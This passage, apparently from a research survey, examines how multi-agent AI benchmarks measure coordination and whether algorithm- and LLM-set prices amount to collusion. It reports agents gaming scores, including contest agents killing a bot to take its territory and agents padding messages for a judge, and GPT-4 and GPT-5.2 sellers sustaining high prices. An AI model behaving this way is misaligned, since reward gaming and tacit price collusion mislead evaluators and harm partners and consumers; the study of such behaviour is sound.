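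The separate scores show weaknesses that the overall score hides. Qwen3-VL-8B was the best of all 11 models at dividing chores but never completed a handoff task. A model can also complete tasks while coordinating poorly. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 63.1% of tasks but followed the rules throughout in only 47.2%, so in at least 15.9% of tasks it must have broken a rule and still reached the goal.

In these main results, however, a single model controls every robot. It receives images from all their cameras and chooses one robot's next action at a time. The scores therefore measure how well one model plans for several robots, and no agent has to respond to another agent's decisions.

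Chen and colleagues compared this single-planner arrangement with real teams on 240 tasks, using four models. The single planner completed 48.0% of tasks, separate agents with messages 39.6%, and separate agents without messages 36.7%. If each arrangement ran once per task, model and camera setting, it had 1,920 runs, and the margin of error for the difference between two arrangements is about 3 points without pairing the results. The 2.9-point gain from messages could therefore be chance, but the single planner's lead over both kinds of team is much clearer.

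The benchmark has no single-robot tasks to serve as a control, and such a control would mean something different for each type of task. One robot could do all the chores in an allocation task, only more slowly. It would have to follow the same order when filling a cabinet, and it would have no other robot to compete with for the knife. Only the handoff tasks require at least two robots, because they assign different stages of the job to different robots.

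### Riedl's test for emergent coordination

Even when agents can't exchange messages, coordination may show up in patterns across their actions. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of ten agents a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten choose the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so to reach any other target, such as 55, some agents must choose a different number from the rest.

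Riedl looks for synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but not separately. For example, suppose a stairway light has a switch at each end, and each switch is up or down at random. You can work out whether the light is on from the positions of both switches, but one position alone doesn't improve your guess, so the pair provides 1 bit of synergy.

One of the tests asks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do:

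S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

Here V is the total minus the target, Xₖ is the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information. A positive S suggests synergy, but a negative S doesn't rule it out, because the formula subtracts information that several agents share several times.

To check for chance patterns, Riedl reshuffled the recorded guesses in two ways. One mixed up which agent had made which guess. The other shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserved that agent's own pattern of guesses but broke its alignment with the rest of the group. Both methods changed only the records, after the game was over, so they don't show how agents would have behaved if a partner had acted differently.

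Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts and found evidence of synergy for every prompt. But only 21 of the 600 groups (3.5%) individually passed the test above at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 30 expected by chance. The combined result was still highly significant, which can happen if many groups fall just short of the threshold. The evidence therefore applies to the groups collectively and not to any particular one.

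The prompts changed how the agents behaved, but success rates did not differ significantly between prompts. The guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only with the prompt that gave each agent a personality and told it to think about what the others might do. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* reports that performance improves only when agents have both synergy and overlapping information. Riedl's regression links that combination to success, but it compares groups that happened to differ in synergy and overlap, so something else may have caused both the combination and the success.

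These agents could respond to one another through the feedback. If one agent's higher guess pushes the total above the target, the others are told "too high" and may lower theirs. Changing that guess and replaying the next round would directly test whether the others respond to it. The game doesn't need a team, since one agent could find the target by repeatedly halving the range. Riedl doesn't claim that groups do better than a single agent.

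### Talk and useful messages

Agents can send many messages without helping each other, so counting messages doesn't reliably measure coordination. Liu and colleagues define communication density as the number of messages divided by N(N − 1), the number of sender–receiver pairs among N agents. Five agents who send 40 messages have a density of 2, whether the messages contain vital data or greetings. In Silo-Bench, agents actively exchanged information and still gave wrong answers.

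Longer discussions don't reliably help either. On three HiddenBench tasks, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 teams succeeded 10.8% of the time after 5 rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Counts of other cooperative acts, such as trades, are also unreliable measures of coordination. In ALEM, GPT-5.4 teams made the most trades, averaging 48.9 to Gemini's 29.3, but earned far less from coordination tasks.

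Rewarding agents for their messages can make the problem worse. Zhang describes agents that send more messages when a judge scores each one. A penalty for repetition would discourage some padding, but an agent could still earn points for original messages that no other agent uses.

A better measure is how much a message changes the result. The experimenter replays the task from the moment before the message arrives, once with the real message and once with a similar one from another task:

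value of a message = average score with the real message − average score with the replacement.

If the warning about the dam raises a team's success rate from 30% to 80%, its effect is 50 percentage points, but it has no effect if everyone already knows about the dam. Zhang's survey found only one training method, C3, that explicitly estimates the effect of individual messages in this way.

Testing messages one at a time can miss useful information that two agents both send. If two agents send the same warning and either one is enough, replacing one changes nothing, but replacing both may cause the team to fail. The experimenter should also replace groups of messages, and repeat each comparison often enough to distinguish a small effect from ordinary variation between runs.

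## What do construct-validity methods add?

In the 1950s, psychologists worked out what kind of evidence would show that a test measures a quality nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. Coordination raises a similar problem, since a team can earn the same score in several ways and each control covers only some of them. Construct-validity methods help researchers decide which results, taken together, would justify calling a benchmark a test of coordination.

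### Testing a claim through its predictions

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) distinguish between using a test score to predict something and explaining what the score measures. In their example, scores on a "test X" correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when the students are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs no further evidence. But if a psychologist claims that test X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that students with high scores may instead care more about their studies.

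The two interpretations of test X, anxiety and academic ambition, predict different results. If the test measures ambition, it should be worse at predicting who sweats when threatened with losing money. In the example, test X also correlates with an established anxiety scale (0.68) and with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is (0.45), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety better than ambition.

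If teammates coordinate by responding to each other, they should change their actions when an experimenter changes a teammate's, and they should lose points when useful messages stop arriving. Their score should not depend on whether they were trained on text about the benchmark. Cronbach and Meehl call such a set of predicted relations a nomological network.

People who define a quality differently will disagree about the evidence for it. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one researcher studying aggressiveness counts only open attacks, while another includes repressed hostility. The blind teams in the Prediction Game cause the same kind of disagreement, because they coordinated according to Lewis's account of conventions but could not respond to one another. A benchmark's designers therefore need to say which kind of coordination they mean before anyone can judge the test.

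A construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'", even after a long run of successful predictions. It is more useful to ask how much of the variation in scores the construct explains. Suppose researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test has a correlation of 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the variation in the creativity test has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also has a correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then creativity explains at most 84% of the variation, with a tentative lower limit of 36%.

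A scoring rule can reward something other than the ability a test is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl describe "empathy" tests in which a judge briefly observes someone and predicts how that person will answer a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge saw people in general, so a high score was not evidence of insight into a particular person. Cross-play scores can mislead in the same way. For example, the models that did well in The Mind adapted to their partners less than people did.

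### When two coordination tests measure solo skill

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same quality. Discriminant evidence is the lack of strong agreement between tests of different qualities. Because every score also reflects the method of testing, they recommend measuring at least two qualities by at least two methods each, then checking four things:

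1. Two methods of measuring the same quality should give clearly related scores.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlation between tests that differ in both quality and method.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between tests of different qualities that use the same method.
4. The qualities should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used.

Suppose researchers give 100 agents three tests: cooking with a stranger, driving in a convoy with a stranger, and finding the way through a maze alone.

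| | Cooking with a stranger | Convoy with a stranger | Solo maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking with a stranger | 1 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Convoy with a stranger | 0.42 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Solo maze | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1 |

On its own, the correlation of 0.42 between the two coordination tests would look like decent convergent evidence. But each of them agrees more closely with the solo maze than with the other. If solo skill were the only thing the two tests had in common, their expected correlation would be 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, which is exactly what the researchers found. The partial correlation, which removes the effect of solo skill, is therefore

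(0.42 − 0.70 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.60²)) = 0.

Among agents with equal solo skill, those that cook well with unfamiliar partners are no better than the others at driving in a convoy. If the correlation between the two coordination tests were 0.65 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.40, which would be some evidence of a shared ability beyond solo skill.

Two games can both need coordination and still have a partial correlation of zero, because each may need a different kind. In CoCoBench, for example, the model that was best at dividing up chores never completed a handoff. The number of agents also matters, because with only 26, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.42 would run from about 0.04 to 0.69, too wide to support either conclusion.

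Campbell and Fiske discuss a real case much like the invented one. In the 1930s, the psychologist R. L. Thorndike compared parts of a "social intelligence" test with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. On average, the three social subtests that Campbell and Fiske examine correlate less with one another (0.28) than with the three mental-alertness subtests (0.36). Campbell and Fiske conclude that the data do not establish social intelligence as a separate quality.

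They also found that the testing method usually influenced scores more than the quality being tested did. The audit by Tessera and colleagues seems to have had this problem. Two of its measures, history-action relevance and private information flow, concern different qualities but rely on similar estimators, and both were far too high for the memoryless ant robot. Agreement between them is not evidence that either is right. Agreement between an information measure and an experiment that changes a partner's actions would be much more convincing, because the two are unlikely to share errors.

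Few AI benchmarks come with evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined the quality they wanted to measure, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. The paper's eight recommendations include defining the quality precisely, keeping unrelated skills out of the test and preparing for models that have already seen the questions. The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, so it doesn't show how common these faults are in multi-agent benchmarks.

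### A contest in cooperative intelligence

The 2023 Melting Pot contest was designed to measure cooperation with strangers. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams of researchers reached the final evaluation, which used 51 held-out scenarios. Each scenario placed a team's agents in one of four simulated worlds with unfamiliar bots that the organisers had trained. In one of these worlds, Clean Up, apples grow only if someone cleans the river, but players earn points only for eating apples. The team's agents outnumbered the bots in some scenarios and were the minority in others.

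The scenarios were not completely new to the entrants. During a ten-day practice phase, the organisers scored agents on 12 of the 51, and teams could adjust their agents in response. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public practice ones more than intended.

The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and partners. But the contest score was the average reward of the entrant's own agents, scaled so that the best baseline scored 1. Harming the bots lowered the score only if it reduced the agents' own reward. Eight teams scored above 1, but many high-scoring teams left the bots with low rewards. In one recorded game, two agents from the same entry killed the only bot and then shared its territory.

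The winning team hard-coded its agents' behaviour separately for each world, but the agents still reacted to other players rather than replaying a fixed script. In Territory: Rooms, where players earn points by claiming walls, each agent began by turning and firing its claiming beam in a set pattern. A neighbour that didn't do the same had to be a bot, and the agents later attacked any bots they could reach. In Clean Up, the agents lined up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners. A cleaner switched to harvesting if it saw enough other players in the water.

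These agents had closed-loop policies and responded to one another. They also used a private convention, the opening pattern, to tell teammates from strangers. Their win is therefore good evidence that they could coordinate among themselves, but poor evidence that they could cooperate with anyone else. Knowing whether an agent is labeled "hard-coded" or "learned" isn't enough to tell which kind of coordination it has.

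The average score also hid that the top two teams did very well in some worlds and very badly in others. If all four worlds measured one general ability, teams that did well in one should tend to do well in the rest. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that ranking teams within each world would have prevented anyone from winning by excelling in only a few, and that measuring the bots' rewards as well would have discouraged antisocial play.

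### High scores without cooperation

Some Melting Pot scenarios reward agents for refusing to cooperate. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the benchmark, tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version that shared rewards during training. One test world was based on the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying a partner but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. When playing with their training partners in this world, prosocial agents earned 18.6 to 22.8 and selfish agents earned 7.1 to 7.3.

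The order reversed when a single agent joined seven bots that always tried to cooperate. Selfish agents then earned 21.3 to 30.9 and prosocial agents 5.5 to 6.0. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a rational agent in this scenario would aim to exploit the bots. An average over both kinds of scenario therefore combines rewards for cooperating with rewards for exploiting cooperators. One of the contest's public practice scenarios used the same set-up.

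In other scenarios, an agent can score well because its partners do the work. The 2021 tests included two kitchens modelled on Overcooked, one open and one divided by a counter so that no cook can make soup alone. The trained agents earned nothing in either kitchen when they played with their training partners. The table shows the results when the researchers added bots that could cook. The "exploiter" is an agent trained directly on the test scenario.

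| Scenario | Six kinds of trained agent | Random agent | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided kitchen, one agent joins three bots | 125.0 to 211.7 | 198.6 | 268.9 |
| Open kitchen, one agent joins three bots | 161.5 to 252.7 | 247.8 | 268.0 |
| Open kitchen, one bot joins three agents | 67.3 to 108.9 | 108.8 | 118.3 |
| Divided kitchen, one bot joins three agents | 0.0 to 0.3 | 0.0 | 34.0 |

An agent that chose its actions at random beat four of the six trained agents in the first scenario and three of the six in the second. Random agents earned nothing without the bots, so the bots must have produced nearly all the soup.

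Leibo and colleagues scaled each scenario's results so that the worst agent scored 0 and the best scored 1. On that scale, the random agent scores (198.6 − 125.0) / (268.9 − 125.0) = 0.51 in the first scenario and 0.81 in each of the next two. A score of 0.81 could be mistaken for skilful teamwork, so comparing each agent with the random one is more informative. In the first scenario, the best trained agent earned 13.1 points more than the random agent, while the exploiter earned 70.3 more, so training achieved about 19% of the improvement known to be possible.

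The contest didn't use the cooking worlds, so these results don't explain its ranking. But any benchmark that mixes tested agents with capable partners needs the same comparison.

### How measurement layouts infer abilities

A measurement layout is a statistical model that estimates an agent's abilities from its scores and from what each task demands. In its simplest form, the probability of success depends on the difference between the agent's ability a and the task's demand d, both on the same scale:

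P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

This is the logistic function. When ability equals demand, the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with an ability of 2 facing a demand of 1 succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. The calculation also works in reverse, so an agent that succeeds on 73% of tasks with a demand of 1 has an estimated ability of 2.

If a task makes several demands, the model can multiply the probabilities of meeting each one. Suppose the same task also requires an agent to defend itself, with a demand of 1.5, and the agent's defensive ability is 0.5. The probability for that part is 0.27, and the predicted chance of overall success is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20. Because the model multiplies the probabilities, a strong ability cannot make up for a weak one.

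Trivedi and colleagues fitted a logistic layout to each of eight contest entries using 90% of the scenarios, then predicted scores on a scale from 0 to 1 in the remaining 10%. They repeated this three times. Across the eight entries, the average squared error was 0.055 for predicting an entry's mean score, 0.026 for the layout and 0.013 for XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that estimates no abilities. These averages are calculated from the entries' individual results, which don't match the lower figures in the contest report's summary row. Each test used only about five scenarios per entry.

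Four of the eight abilities in this layout were each just ability in one of the four worlds. A low "Clean Up ability" mostly restates that an entry scored badly in Clean Up, and doesn't show whether its agents failed to share the work, see the river or find the apples.

### What the leading entries were good at

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, instead used demands that describe social situations. Trivedi and colleagues had marked each of 16 demands as present or absent in every scenario, and Tešić and colleagues kept seven, including reciprocity, following conventions and visiting an unfamiliar group.

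Because these demands are only present or absent, the fitted model does not use the logistic function. It gives each entry seven abilities θ, one per demand, and a single "base chance" ρ, all between 0 and 1. The predicted score is the product of seven numbers: the matching θ for each demand that is present and ρ for each one that is absent. The table applies this rule to the average estimates for two entries. One is Team 1's best entry, which scored highest of the eight in the contest report's analysis.

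| | Team 1, entry 3 | Team 4, entry 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Ability as a visitor | 0.974 | 0.508 |
| Reciprocity ability | 0.416 | 0.820 |
| Predicted score, no demands | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Predicted score, visiting only | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Predicted score, reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Team 1's predicted score is 0.837⁷ = 0.29 when a scenario makes no demands and 0.837⁶ × 0.416 = 0.14 when it requires only reciprocity. A single overall ranking would hide that Team 1 has a higher predicted score than Team 4 unless a scenario requires reciprocity, which halves Team 1's score but hardly changes Team 4's.

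Tešić and colleagues found that higher-scoring entries generally had a higher base chance, while some lower-scoring entries were estimated to be better at reciprocating, following conventions and helping newcomers. They suggest the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not require these social abilities.

The high base chances are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The base chance enters the formula once for every absent demand, so an entry that was 20% better in every scenario would also have a higher base chance, without specialising in anything. The ability estimates are stronger evidence. An entry that was better everywhere should also have higher abilities, but Team 1's estimate for reciprocity was only about half of Team 4's.

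The name "base chance" is also misleading. Tešić and colleagues describe it as the probability of success when no demands are present, but their formula gives ρ⁷ in that case, not ρ. A small difference in base chance therefore becomes a large difference in predicted score. A base chance of 0.85 gives 0.32, while 0.76 gives 0.15. Also, if an ability is higher than the base chance, adding the corresponding demand raises the predicted score. This happens with Team 1's ability as a visitor, so its predicted score is higher when it visits an unfamiliar group, even though a demand should make a scenario harder.

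### Why a good prediction is not enough

The labels that people give the scenarios determine which abilities a layout can identify. In the contest data, "time pressure", "partner choice" and "ostracism" were present in exactly the same scenarios, as were "teaching" and "sanctioning". Tešić and colleagues dropped the duplicates and kept "time pressure" and "teaching". But because the scenarios never separate time pressure from partner choice, their scores can't provide what Campbell and Fiske call discriminant evidence. No analysis of them could show whether an entry coped well with time pressure or chose its partners well.

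Tešić and colleagues also discarded six other demands because scores were not lower when they were present. The remaining seven therefore look like sources of difficulty partly because of how the researchers chose them. The researchers suggest that the discarded demands might also reflect important abilities, but the study had too few scenarios to find out.

Some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, which left the estimates very uncertain. For one of Team 9's entries, the plausible range for helping newcomers ran from 0.30 to 0.91. The model also didn't include the world as a factor. If most scenarios that require reciprocity take place in one or two worlds, an entry that navigates those worlds poorly will seem bad at reciprocity.

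The tests of prediction were also fairly easy. For each entry with a full set of games, Tešić and colleagues averaged the scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave 16 averages per scenario and 816 in total. They used 653 of these to fit the model. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, they did not hold out whole scenarios. If they split the averages at random, the model had already been fitted to other scores from nearly every scenario on which they tested it. Even so, it predicted some entries poorly, and they reported ability profiles only where it explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

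Better prediction would not prove that the abilities exist, because a method can predict scores without identifying what causes them. XGBoost and a neural network called TabPFN, neither of which models abilities, predicted the scores slightly better than the layouts did.

An experiment could directly test reciprocity, one of the inferred abilities. In Clean Up, some bots clean only when enough other players are cleaning. Researchers could run the same entry with those bots and with bots that clean on a fixed schedule, keeping the map and number of players the same. If the layout is right about reciprocity, entries with a high reciprocity estimate should gain more than the others from partners that reciprocate. This prediction could turn out to be wrong, and it is the kind that Cronbach and Meehl had in mind.

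### A control for each rival explanation

The same approach works for any claim that a team coordinates. The table lists the rival explanations, with a control for each and the result that would count against it. Unfamiliar states can explain a low score with new partners, while the other explanations mostly concern high scores or apparent gains. A team may pass one control and fail another. The contest's winner would probably have done so, because its agents responded to one another but relied on a private convention.

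| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would rule it out | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Use many random starts that call for different actions | The team wins more often than any fixed sequence could | Ellis and colleagues, SMACv2 |
| Shared cue | Keep the cue the same and force one agent to act differently | A teammate's later actions change | Jaques and colleagues, social influence |
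| Convention | Pair the agent with partners that follow different, known conventions | The score stays close to its self-play level | Hu and colleagues, Hanabi |
| Unfamiliar states | Train agents from situations that other pairs have left behind | The agents handle these situations with their own partners but still fail with new ones | Gessler and colleagues, Overcooked |
| Solo skill | Give one agent the whole job and the team's full budget | The single agent does clearly worse | Tessera and colleagues, ALEM |
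| Partners' skill | Replace the agent with one that acts at random, then with one that stands still | Both replacements clearly lower the score | Leibo and colleagues, cooking (random agent only) |
| Prior knowledge | Use new tasks, and partners with newly invented conventions | The score holds up | Chirra and colleagues, two new kitchens |
| Noise | Run the same system again on the same tasks | The gain is clearly larger than the gaps between identical runs | Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, retail tasks |

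## When are high prices set by algorithms collusion?

Two pricing programs may both charge high prices because each would retaliate if the other cut its price, or because neither has learned that a lower price would earn more. The programs respond to each other only in the first case. Economists who study algorithmic pricing therefore face the same problem as designers of cooperative benchmarks, which is to tell whether agents are responding to each other. These economists disagree about whether the second case counts as collusion.

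### A repeated pricing game

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price in every period. They earn 8 each if both choose high and 5 each if both choose low. If one undercuts the other, it earns 12 and the other earns 2. In a single period, a seller earns more by choosing low, whatever its rival does. The Nash equilibrium of the one-period game is therefore for both to choose low, meaning that neither could gain by changing its price alone.

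The high price can be stable when the sellers compete repeatedly. Let δ be the discount factor, so that a profit of 1 in the next period is worth δ now. Suppose each seller charges the high price until the other undercuts it, then charges the low price forever.

1. Staying high earns 8 + 8δ + 8δ² + … = 8/(1 − δ).
2. Undercutting earns 12 once and 5 in every later period, which is worth 12 + 5δ/(1 − δ).
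3. Staying high is at least as good if 8/(1 − δ) ≥ 12 + 5δ/(1 − δ).
4. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 8 ≥ 12 − 7δ, so δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, staying high is worth 80 and undercutting is worth 57.

Suppose instead that the rival charges the high price whatever happens. Undercutting then earns 12 in every period, which beats 8 at any discount factor. With δ = 0.9, undercutting has a total discounted value of 120. Two sellers who never react and never undercut are each giving up 4 per period, but their records are identical to those of the first pair. The high price alone therefore doesn't prove collusion, because the pairs differ only in what would happen after a price cut, and neither seller makes one.

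### Programs that learned to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). Each entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging price a in situation s, which here is the pair of prices from the previous period. After each period, the program updates one entry:

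new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation].

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. Because the formula includes future profits, undercutting gets a low value if it leads to a situation where the rival charges little. At time t, the program picks a random price with probability e^(−βt), which shrinks towards zero, and otherwise picks the price with the highest estimate. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries, so learning is slow, taking an average of 850,000 periods at mid-range settings.

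Each seller in this market has a cost of 1 per unit, and seller 1's sales are

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

A lower price therefore attracts customers gradually instead of capturing the whole market. The Nash price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' combined profit, is about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain:

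Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

In the game above, sellers who averaged a profit of 7.4 would have a profit gain of (7.4 − 5)/(8 − 5) = 0.8, or 80%. The programs' gains ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings.

Two controls suggested that the programs had learned more than a habit of charging high prices. Programs without memory cannot punish a price cut, and their profit gains were only slightly higher than the coarse grid of prices could explain. Punishment also does little to deter programs that give little weight to future profits. When the researchers lowered that weight, δ, from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from 85% to 16%, and the grid could account for about 12 of those 16 points.

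### Forcing one seller to cut its price

To see whether the programs punished price cuts, Calvano and colleagues took 1,000 sessions in which learning had finished and forced one program to charge whatever price would earn it the most in that period. Both programs then returned to their learned rules. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival typically cut its price by about 13% in the next period, to around 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in over 95% of cases and lowered the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3% to 4% on average.

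This is direct evidence that the programs responded to each other, which few cooperative benchmarks provide. But their learned strategies depended heavily on their partners. When the researchers paired programs from different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again as the new partners adapted to each other. The high prices thus relied on something like the private conventions that make self-play agents fail in cross-play.

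### High prices from poor learning

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call high prices "genuine" collusion if punishment sustains them and "spurious" if the programs are missing a chance to earn more. They compared two ways of exploring in a market where customers buy from the cheaper seller and will pay up to 2 for a product that costs sellers 1. Programs without memory should compete the price down almost to cost, and those that explored at random did, nearly always settling on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

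Other programs used optimistic initialisation, in which every estimate starts far too high. Each price the program tries earns less than estimated, so it switches to another until the estimates match the profits earned. These programs settled on prices well above cost, even with a one-period memory and a discount factor near zero, which makes future punishment irrelevant. In these cases, rivals did not punish forced price cuts.

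A program can get stuck this way in the toy game. Suppose it tries the low price while its rival is also charging low, and records a value of 5. Later it earns 8 at the high price. If it explores no further, its estimate for the low price will stay at 5, even though that price would now earn 12. Updating every estimate after each period, including those for prices the program didn't charge, makes this mistake less likely, but the program needs enough information about the market to calculate what those prices would have earned.

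The economist Xavier Lambin goes further and attributes the high prices in this literature to simultaneous learning. He argues that the apparent punishments are spurious too, and that misreading them has led to misguided policy advice.

High prices can also arise without threats even when sellers competently pursue their own profit. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which learns to earn nearly as much on average as the best fixed price would have earned. The other can draw its prices from a fixed distribution, without reacting to anything. Prices still rise above the competitive level as long as the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. Some of these pairs of strategies are even a Nash equilibrium with near-monopoly prices, so neither seller could gain by switching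 to another algorithm. These pairs don't fit either category in the 2023 paper, because neither seller is punishing the other or making a mistake. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include them.

### Does the rival's reaction deter cheating?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the forced price-cut test on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs and found the same pattern, with the rival lowering its price in 1,013 pairs. But when they forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival still lowered its own in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51. In 914 pairs, every combination of starting prices led back to the same resting point, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

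These findings do not rule out punishment. A seller can deter cheating with a rule that punishes every departure from the usual price, whether up or down. Calvano and colleagues class this as genuine collusion in their 2023 paper, though they call the behaviour puzzling. In the original study, after a small forced price cut, both programs went on to charge even less than the forced price, which would be odd if they were merely returning to their usual prices.

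The more serious objection concerns the kind of cheating that the test examines. Suppose a seller in the toy game punishes a cut by charging the low price for one period, then returns to the high price whatever its rival did in the meantime. With δ = 0.95, the rival has three options over two periods:

- Staying high earns 8 + 0.95 × 8 = 15.6.
- Cutting once and going straight back to the high price earns 12 + 0.95 × 2 = 13.9.
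- Cutting and staying low during the punishment earns 12 + 0.95 × 5 = 16.75.

A test that forces a program to cut its price for only one period can make cheating look unprofitable when a slightly better plan for cheating would raise profit. In the programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained, the one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best possible plan against each partner's fixed rule raised profit by 17.5% on average. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have gained by cheating.

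This seems to conflict with the 2020 study, in which both programs were playing a best response in about half of the sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute that result, but they describe the losses the study reports in the other sessions as one-step losses, whereas their own figure covers whole plans. They also trained most of their programs differently, for a fixed two million periods with regular restarts. Still, their result shows that a program can respond to price cuts without making them unprofitable. The high prices may last only because neither program tries a profitable way of cheating.

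Q-learning is also an old and slow method. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used faster algorithms that choose from a continuous range of prices and can reach high prices within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, the algorithms learned to punish price cuts enough to make a one-period cut unprofitable.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set high prices without any training in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in the same kind of market. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of history and could leave itself notes. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or retaliation. One version of the instructions repeated that profit was important, and the other added that undercutting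 a competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs each, both versions led to prices above the Nash level, and the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly.

To look for punishment, the researchers first searched the agents' plans and found 239 sentences about price wars, 221 of which were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then reset the game to earlier points and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. This shows that such plans can raise prices, although the researchers also erased the agent's other notes. Whether the rival would have punished a price cut remains unknown from this test.

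The second method was a regression estimating how an agent's price varies with its own and its rival's previous prices. When the rival's last price was lower by 1 unit, the agent's price was lower by 0.103 with the first version of the instructions and by 0.022 with the second. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment. But a seller that cares only about current profit would also follow a rival's cut, because its own best price falls. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that such a seller in this market would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit the rival cuts. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the regression covers ordinary price movements instead of forced cuts. Still, a coefficient of 0.103 is weak evidence of punishment, since a seller that never punishes could produce a larger one.

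In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, well above the Nash price, and profits were about 43% of the way from the Nash to the monopoly level.

### Replaying the market with a forced cut

Tran and Yu tested for punishment by running two copies of a market from the same point with the same random seeds, and forcing a seller in one copy to cut its price for one period. Some variation in the models' answers was still unavoidable. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced to drop to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period, compared with 1.81 in the undisturbed copy, the rival's response is 1 per unit of the forced cut.

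They applied this test to Q-learning programs, prompted language models, and small models they trained by reinforcement learning with different partners. One partner played tit-for-tat, copying the model's last price, and another cheated by undercutting. After training, each model played against a copy of itself. The profit index is 0 at the Nash level and 1 at the monopoly level. The last column concerns the price cut that would earn the most in a single period.

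| Seller | Profit index | Rival's response per unit of cut | Result for the seller that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.86 | 1.30 | Loses |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained in self-play | 0.10 | 0.00 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained with tit-for-tat | 0.96 | 0.00 | Gains |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained with a cheater | 0.96 | 1.00 | Loses |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | 0.18 | 0.23 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |

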